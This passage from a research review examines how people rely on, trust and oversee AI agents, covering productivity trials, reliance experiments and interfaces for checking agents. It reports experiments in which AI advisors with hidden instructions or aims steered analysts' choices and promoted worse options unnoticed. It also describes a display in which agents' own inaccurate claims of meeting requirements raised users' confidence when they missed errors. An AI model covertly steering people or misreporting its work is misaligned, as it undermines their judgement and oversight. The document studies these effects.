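| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
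| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

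METR thinks these gaps make the estimates too low, since the missing people and tasks are the ones developers expected AI to help most. That is likely, but it relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. The measurements also had problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of them. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but the trial can't establish by how much.

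People overestimate how much time AI saves outside programming too. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. People predicted that a chatbot would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which wasn't statistically significant. They predicted their unaided time well, but expected an AI-assisted task to take 43 seconds when it took 86. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds. On the easier tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with AI than without it.

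People didn't learn this from using the chatbot. Participants who had to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for participants who had worked alone, and they were less likely to recognise that the new tasks would be quicker without it. The manager's four-hour analysis is different because half an hour of instructions is a small part of the total. For a job that takes five minutes by hand, instructing the agent may take all the time it would save.

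Time savings can also overstate how much value AI adds. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast. Their median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that AI encourages people to do extra work that wasn't worth doing before. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time, even though the project may not have needed one.

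Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

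### What people say about trust and checking

The largest survey of programmers' trust in AI comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and received more than 49,000 responses (*2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025). The share who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84% in a year. Over the same period, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33% (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*), and distrust rose from 31% to 46% (Tech Brew, 2025).

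People can sensibly use a tool more while trusting it less, for instance if they check its output. The news article *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026) describes "trust but verify" as developers' normal way of working. Trust may have fallen because users learned from mistakes, or because more sceptical people started using the tools. Only about 31% of respondents used agents at least once a month, so most answers probably concern chatbots and code completion.

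The survey's sample isn't random either, since frequent visitors to the site were more likely to see the survey. Comparisons with 2026 are even harder because, as Our World in Data notes, the question about use changed that year from using AI tools "in your development process" to using AI tools or agents "in your role at work".

Outside programming, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University researchers, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used AI. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task. Trust may lead people to check less, but people may also feel confident in an AI because the task is routine and needs little checking.

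Surveys like these are good evidence of what people believe, including about their own work habits. Like trust questionnaires, they can't show whether the trust is justified. They also can't show how well people check the agent's work, because a developer who skims every change and one who tests every change might both say that they verify it.

### Testing an agent on past work

A user who repeatedly gives an agent the same kind of job can replace some of this guesswork with a small test, using past work with a known answer. The manager could take last year's supplier review, remove her conclusions from the folder, and give the agent the data and instructions she would give it for a new job. She should write down beforehand what counts as a right result, since she may otherwise accept one because it looks polished. She can check the result quickly because she already knows what went wrong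 with each supplier.

A random selection of past jobs gives the fairest estimate of how often the agent will succeed. Jobs near the limit of what it can do are better for finding weaknesses, but they would make it look worse than it is on ordinary work, so the two sets need separate scores. That limit may not be where a person would expect, because tasks that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for an AI, as Dreyfuss and Raux's maths problems show. Varying what the jobs demand is therefore more useful than choosing jobs that people find hard.

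*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) does this formally, using two language models to rate tasks on 18 capabilities such as switching between tasks and recognising patterns. The manager could do it informally by noting that her analysis needs both arithmetic and the ability to notice that a blank date might mean a missing delivery. Only a spreadsheet with blanks would test the second ability.

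Running the same job several times shows whether the agent makes the same choices each time. If two runs rank the suppliers differently, the manager should look for the choice that caused the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an agent that always drops blank rows will make the same mistake every time. Repeat runs also can't replace testing on a variety of jobs. If both runs of each job always gave the same result, ten runs on five jobs would provide no more information than one run of each.

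Suppose she tries ten different past jobs and the agent gets eight right. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with this result:

(s + z²/2n ± z · √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the share of successes, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With s = 0.8 and n = 10, this comes to (0.992 ± 0.314)/1.384, or about 49% to 94%. These are the ranges for some other results:

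| Jobs right | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |

Eight successes in ten trials aren't enough to tell whether the agent exceeds the 66% success rate above which it's worth delegating the supplier analysis and checking the result. An agent with a true rate of 60% would succeed at least eight times in about one such test in six. If the agent kept succeeding 80% of the time, the manager would need about 50 jobs before the whole range of plausible success rates lay above 66%. A perfect score isn't conclusive either, because a fault that ruins one job in 20 has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten trials.

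Ten trials are still enough to rule out the extremes. If the agent gets only two right, its true success rate is very unlikely to be above 66%, and the manager can stop testing. She will also have seen how it fails, so she will know what to look for in the next page.

The manager should repeat the test when the model changes, because a new release can move a task across the boundary of what the AI can do, as Dell'Acqua and his colleagues point out. The manager should ignore small differences in the total score. If an agent's true success rate stays at 65%, its scores on two separate sets of ten jobs will differ by at least three jobs about a quarter of the time. It helps to reuse the same jobs and compare the results one by one. If the new version fails a job that the old one always got right, the manager can run that job a few more times to find out whether the agent has become worse at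 it or failed by chance.

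## Experiments on when people accept AI answers and choices

The catering manager can estimate how often an agent succeeds by testing it on ten past jobs, but she still has to decide whether to accept a particular result. Most experiments on that decision use single answers from an AI or a statistical formula. In 2026, researchers also began running them with agents that carry out a whole analysis.

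### When people could have said "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how often people decline to answer a question they are unsure about when they have an AI to consult. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to invent them. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

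In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Three later experiments added payments for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
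| AI on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no money (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, money, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, money, with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% with AI. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

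Having money at stake partly reduced the harm. People asked the AI less often and got more questions right, and in the two experiments with reminders they also declined more often. But they still did badly. In the first experiment with reminders, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average person without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to reply. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, in which people mistakenly believed the AI and the threshold didn't move. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, it makes sense to answer whenever you are more than 50% sure. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people playing for money reported an average confidence of 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Someone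 who is 74% sure should answer even if their threshold hasn't changed.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, and a bored participant who would leave a blank without AI can copy the AI's answer when one is available. The share of questions that people declined without AI ranged from 17% to 44%, depending on the set-up.

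These results don't show whether access to AI helps or harms people overall. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong to rule out sensible delegation, so following the advice could do almost nothing but harm. If the AI were usually right, declining to answer would often be a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right. They also found that three stronger models from 2026 often answered these questions correctly, except for the hardest question.

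Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, come closer to measuring the overall effect because they secretly varied whether the AI was right. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, access to AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, so access would help on average if the AI was right more than about 38% of the time. People became more confident even when the AI had misled them, and neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy removed the pattern.

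### Rejecting good advice

People also turn down advice that would have helped them. This habit is usually called algorithm aversion, after Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do given their application details, and could choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less willing to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

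Participants who had seen both records had enough information to choose the better forecaster, but many still chose the worse one. It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a model after seeing it make errors, but they lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made larger ones. Parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment behaved similarly when they avoided a mostly useful chatbot after seeing its strange mistakes.

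*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seemed to find that people rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. Participants all received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When they estimated a man's weight from a photograph, participants moved an average of 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. The preference shrank when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living discounted the algorithm's advice more than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

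The two results are compatible because Logg and her colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people as advisors, and their participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Even participants who showed "appreciation" may have relied on the algorithm too little. A weight of 0.45 is slightly below the 0.5 they would give it by averaging the two estimates, which is often a good policy when neither side is clearly better informed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review which found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's estimate.

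Experts show the same reluctance with modern AI. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI tool that read chest X-rays better than two-thirds of them did. Seeing the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the tool's reading too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also treated the two readings as independent evidence, although both came from the same image, so agreement reassured them more than it should have.

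### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. The main comparison is between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone:

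g = (combination's average score − better one's average score) / standard deviation

The measure is Hedges' g, which also includes a small correction for sample size. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so combinations did somewhat worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. They still did better than people alone, by 0.64. Similarly, the manager in the invoice example did much better with the AI's advice than alone, but slightly worse than the AI.

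The average also combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI by 0.46 when people did better alone than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI did better alone. In a task where the AI gives a verdict and the person decides, scoring below the AI means that the person's overrides did more harm than good. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence of under-reliance as well as over-reliance, though it can't separate them.

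The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because choosing the better of two scores after seeing the results favours whichever score was lucky. A bigger limitation is that only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something, such as a piece of writing. Combinations seemed to do better on those tasks than on decisions, but their average gain of 0.19 wasn't statistically significant. The search for studies also ended in mid-2023, when agents that work through a job alone barely existed.

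### An agent with a randomly assigned preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people who delegate to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. The catering manager had made few of them. Her agent decided what counted as late and whether a small order should count as much as a large one, and a competent analyst could have decided either question differently. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of choices like these.

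The participants were 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused an effect. They had about an hour of work to do with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. A fictional farming cooperative had offered its members a subsidised advice service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board's test was whether the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices:

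- Measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of operating cost.
- Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels directly and adjust for other differences between them.
- Estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership.
- Count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying anything, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The final recommendation was a fifth choice with its own coin flip.

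On the four analytical choices, participants took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so participants would have taken it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. An option's share of choices was 72 percentage points higher when the agent argued for it than when the agent argued against it (86 − 14).

The researchers registered four effects to estimate, which limits the scope for picking out striking results afterwards:

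| What the agent's preference might change | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken on an analytical choice | +53 | below 0.001 |

The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German news site KIberblick. The delay makes the registration a somewhat weaker safeguard, but it can hardly explain an effect of 72 points.

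The last row of the table covers analysts who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. In 77% of the decisions, however, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and KIberblick notes that many participants probably had no opinion at that point. In 39%, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

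The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was not statistically significant, but each participant made only one recommendation, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect of 17 points. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't registered, the coin flips for those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The result needs repeating on new participants, but the mechanism is simple. Each choice could move the estimate by several points, according to a Chinese report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%, so the earlier choices could change the recommendation.

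When participants explained their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, while 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and none suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's preferences.

The evidence doesn't show that the analysts were steered without noticing, although the German headline claims they were. Analysts who have to justify a method will normally give a statistical reason rather than name the colleague who suggested it, and they may repeat an argument because it convinced them. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. But a board reading the analysts' explanations could not have told how much of the analysis the agent had decided.

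The 86% comes from one task with synthetic data and from analysts who knew the methods but not the subject. People may hold firmer views in their own field. Neither experience nor education reliably reduced the effect, but a trial of 50 people could detect only large differences between groups. The agent was also told to favor certain options, though ordinary agents favor some options too. Without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

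The same agent may have protected people from outright mistakes. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and 55% of their analyses (6 of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (3 of 50) for those who used the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. They had chosen to work without it, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. If the agent accounts for even part of the gap in flaws, an analyst who gave it up to protect their independence would be more likely to make serious errors.

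### Whether it is wrong to defer when no answer is right

None of these analysts over-relied on the agent by the usual definition, because neither option was wrong. Their choice was defensible, since they knew little about farming, had no reason to prefer one measure of productivity to another, and were given honest reasons by the agent. Taking its suggestion saved time without making the analysis less sound.

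Although the options were equally defensible as statistics, they weren't necessarily equally useful to the board. Weighting farms by production shows whether the service raises the cooperative's total harvest, while counting them equally shows whether it helps a typical member. The board should choose which question to answer, or at least know that somebody has chosen. The same is true of the manager, who might care much more about a late delivery for a wedding than about a late box of napkins.

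The analysts mostly followed the agent whichever side the coin flip gave it. If one option had suited the board better and the analysts had been weighing the case for each, they would have tended to settle on that option regardless of the agent's side. An honest argument for one side can be hard to resist when nobody presents the other, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it.

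Presenting a result as if it didn't depend on the agent's suggestion is a worse fault than accepting the suggestion. Turner (2026), writing as a data analyst in *AI advice and expert judgment*, says that before signing an analysis he wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An agent can rerun the numbers with the other options in minutes. The board needs to know if the recommendation changes, but if it stays the same, the choice didn't matter much.

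Deference causes a different problem when many people use the same agent. If a board hires two analysts for independent opinions and both defer to the same agent, the board may get one model's preferences twice and mistake the agreement for confirmation. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test a hypothesis that teams of human researchers had already tested on the same data. A single agent run explored more of the possible choices than a human team did, but the agents as a group explored fewer than the human teams as a group. Agents are not always so uniform. Those in Bertran and colleagues' study produced conflicting analyses, though that study used four models and deliberately varied the prompts.

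Users also may not notice when an advisor has a bad motive. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be worse. Some advisors had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and by up to 20 in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisors helpful.

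### Handing over a whole analysis

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied how handing over more or less of a job to AI affects the quality of the work and people's understanding of it. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, who talked aloud as they worked. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

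The task came from a real hiring test that normally allowed several days. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions said that the dataset doesn't record who left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving. Without guidance, the agent made the subtle mistake of building the stand-in from certain columns, such as measures of how people work, and then using the same columns to predict it. The model would score 90% or more because it was predicting its own inputs. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

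Ma and colleagues report that people who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Part of that pattern comes from the design, because participants who spent the half hour exploring the data and never trained a model could not have trained a flawed one. The differences in validity they report between groups are also small. Experts, classified by self-rated experience and confidence, averaged 59% for validity, and novices averaged 50%.

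The differences in understanding were larger. After the task, participants answered questions about their own work, including what the model was, what served as a proxy for leaving, and whether the dataset recorded who had left. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Eight of the 20 participants could not say whether the dataset recorded departures, although the instructions had told them. Two designers submitted notebooks that were 100% complete but scored zero for understanding.

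Expertise didn't help people who stopped checking the agent's work, and three of the eight experts also scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three subagents (helper agents that each take part of a job) and ran out of time before reviewing their output. The experts who did best explored the data before building anything, split the job into parts and criticised the agent's output.

Participants who understood their work better seemed to finish less of it. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven with a usable score. This gap was statistically significant, but it probably exaggerates the conflict between understanding and finishing. The researchers appear to have scored people only on the parts they had reached, and it is easier to explain a little work than a lot. With several days instead of 30 minutes,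 a careful person could have both finished the model and understood it. The study had only 20 participants, and Ma and colleagues appropriately present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

Before the session, participants also reported how much they trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted it more ended the session more confident in their output (rank correlation 0.68) and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Trust may not have caused the confidence, because participants with more expertise also tended to trust the AI more (correlation 0.51). One designer who had little trust in AI and knew little about data science said she felt "uncomfortable asking AI to do it" but needed to.

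### Taking advice and giving permission to act

People who will take an AI's advice may not let it act for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* compares people's willingness to do each, using everyday moral dilemmas such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then built three AI advisors for each person. One recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite decision. The third matched the person's values in both its decision and its reasons.

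When participants chose which advisor to ask about a dilemma, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but disagreed with their decision. They chose it about 8 percentage points more often than the advisor that matched them on both and 10 points more often than the one that matched only their decision. Perhaps they wanted to be challenged by an advisor who shared their values.

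The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. They moved towards the advisor that matched both, although no advisor was a clear favourite. They were also warier of giving an advisor more control, wanting none of the three in 12% of choices when the advisor would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

This caution makes sense, since people can ignore bad advice but can't take back a message that an agent has sent. It also means that a company can't use a high rate of accepting advice, such as the 86% in the farming trial, to predict how many of its staff would let an agent act unsupervised.

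The tasks were hypothetical, however, and no participant faced the consequences of a message an advisor had sent. Ma and colleagues found that how much people said they would delegate was only weakly related to how much they did delegate. The 38% may therefore be a poor guide to how many people would refuse to let an agent act when they had a deadline and could turn on auto-approve.

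## Experiments on interfaces for steering and checking agents

The catering manager might have caught the 140 dropped orders in the plan, the trace or the finished page. But the agent wrote in the plan only that it would clean the dates, the trace scrolled past in a side panel, and the page didn't include the orders. Designers have proposed better versions of all three, and since 2025 researchers have been testing them on people, mostly in experiments with fewer than 50 participants.

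### Editing the plan before work starts

Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, lets people edit an agent's plan before the agent starts using a web browser. In an example from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), someone buying museum tickets could change the plan so that the agent prefers the museums' own websites to other sellers. The user can also take over the browser at any point, and must approve actions that can't be undone.

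*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing with 248 people. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and then carried it out in a simulation. The study tested the effects of people taking part in the planning, the execution or both. Taking part helped people repair poor plans and fix errors during execution, so the agents did better. But people made the plan worse in some tasks, and they reported more mental effort and less confidence in their decisions.

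Taking part also failed to bring people's trust into line with the results. He et al. propose that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. The experiment appeared in April 2025, and its agent would be far behind today's. Better plans have fewer faults for people to fix and more good steps for them to spoil, so editing may help less now. Better plans also look more plausible, so the problem with trust probably remains.

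People who edit an agent's plan still have to check its work, because they can't foresee every choice. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, seven added preferences during planning, but several changed their goals after seeing some results, for instance by adding dishes to an order after reading the menu. The paper also cites research on Cocoa, another system for planning and working with an agent, in which users spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction.

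*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites and reached a similar conclusion. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person had to engage. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but the 48 participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. In terms of the delegation formula, a plan seems to raise the agent's chance of success (p) more than the user's chance of catching an error (d).

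Participants needed a way to intervene, but they also had to recognise, while the agent was running, when their judgement was needed. No strategy did best on every participant rating.

### Steering while the agent works

A user can look for such moments in the trace, but several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip the reasoning an agent displays because reading it takes too much time or attention.

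Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like wasted time, and 11 also switched to other work while they waited. They couldn't tell in advance whether a job would take seconds or an hour.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that reads the agent's trace and unfinished work so that the user doesn't have to. It lists decisions the agent has made without being asked, along with ideas the user might want to explore. In one example, a product manager is building a web tool for organising shared meals, and the panel lists the agent's choice of a formula for calculating the number of dishes from the number of guests. She can ask the panel about the formula without disturbing the agent, which receives nothing until she messages it. The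 designers first tried cards that popped up while the user waited, but these were too distracting.

Sixteen people then spent about 15 minutes on one task with Sidecar and 15 minutes on another without it. Half of them made short videos with Veo 3.1, and the others built small web tools with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
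|---|---|---|
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |

An interface can keep people on the page without helping them supervise. One participant in the condition without Sidecar stayed on the agent's tab while looking at a phone. The researchers collected questionnaires, activity logs and interviews, which don't measure whether the finished videos and tools were better. The extra mental workload came partly from working out how the panel's suggestions related to the agent's work, especially when the suggestions were about work several steps ahead.

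A line saying that the agent had dropped 140 orders would have been enough for the catering manager. But a language model chooses which decisions Sidecar lists, and if it leaves one out, a user might assume that nothing important had happened.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users said that when an agent makes a mistake, the error may spread if they let the agent continue, but they lose the good work if they restart. The researchers built VibeTrace, which draws a run as a diagram of recorded actions. The user can pick an earlier step and add a correction, and the agent continues from that step on a new branch. With VibeTrace, the manager could have gone back to the moment when the script crashed, explained the blank dates and kept all the earlier work.

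In a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace than with ordinary logs. The system also turns corrections into written instructions, called skills, that the agent can reuse. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, these skills raised the pass rate from 65.0% to 68.0% and cut costs by 15.5%. These results measure the benefit of reusing past experience, not of forking a run. Forking can restore a file, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

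### Finding errors in finished work

People often return to an agent only after it has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors at that point, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The researchers began with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three jobs at once, checking and correcting the agent as they liked. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using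 the official website.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display justified the answer in a few sentences linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers from an agent running GPT-4o.

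| | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own questions, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were. People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable, and one explained that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart clearly shows that a process is sensible, but readers can easily miss a step that was executed badly. For example, the manager's plan to read the sheet, clean the dates and rank the suppliers would have looked fine as a flowchart.

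For the last study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and the agent ran on GPT-5.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which here is the difference between the two displays' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so g is −41/62, or about −0.65 after correction for sample size. The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5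 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

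The new display doesn't seem to have helped people find more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

People therefore missed just as many errors as before but felt more confident when they did. The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A checklist might work better if the ticks were based on something other than the agent's account.

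All of these estimates are rough. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it. Some participants contributed more than one missed error, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

### Showing the choices an agent didn't make

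An answer can meet every requirement on a checklist and still be wrong for the person who asked. In the aquarium example from *Agentic Path Maps*, a study also led by Grunde-McLaughlin, the agent reported the price on the website, but the teacher owed a surcharge on arrival because some pupils weren't state residents. The paper calls such a price task-valid, because it satisfies the request as written, but not user-valid, because it doesn't fit the teacher's circumstances.

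Being better at finding prices would not have helped the agent, because the request did not include where the pupils lived. The researchers' remedy is the path map, which shows the results of other reasonable choices alongside the agent's own.

The researchers tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Participants considered two questions, whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. Experts had supplied nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine. They estimated the answer to each question before and after seeing the analyses.

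People gave an extreme result much less weight when they could see alternatives. The weight of advice, which measures how far they moved from their first estimate towards that result, was 0.28 lower (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41). Their final estimates also tended to be closer to the median of the nine results. But the range of answers they considered plausible was only slightly wider when they saw several analyses instead of one, even though the analyses disagreed about the direction of the effect.

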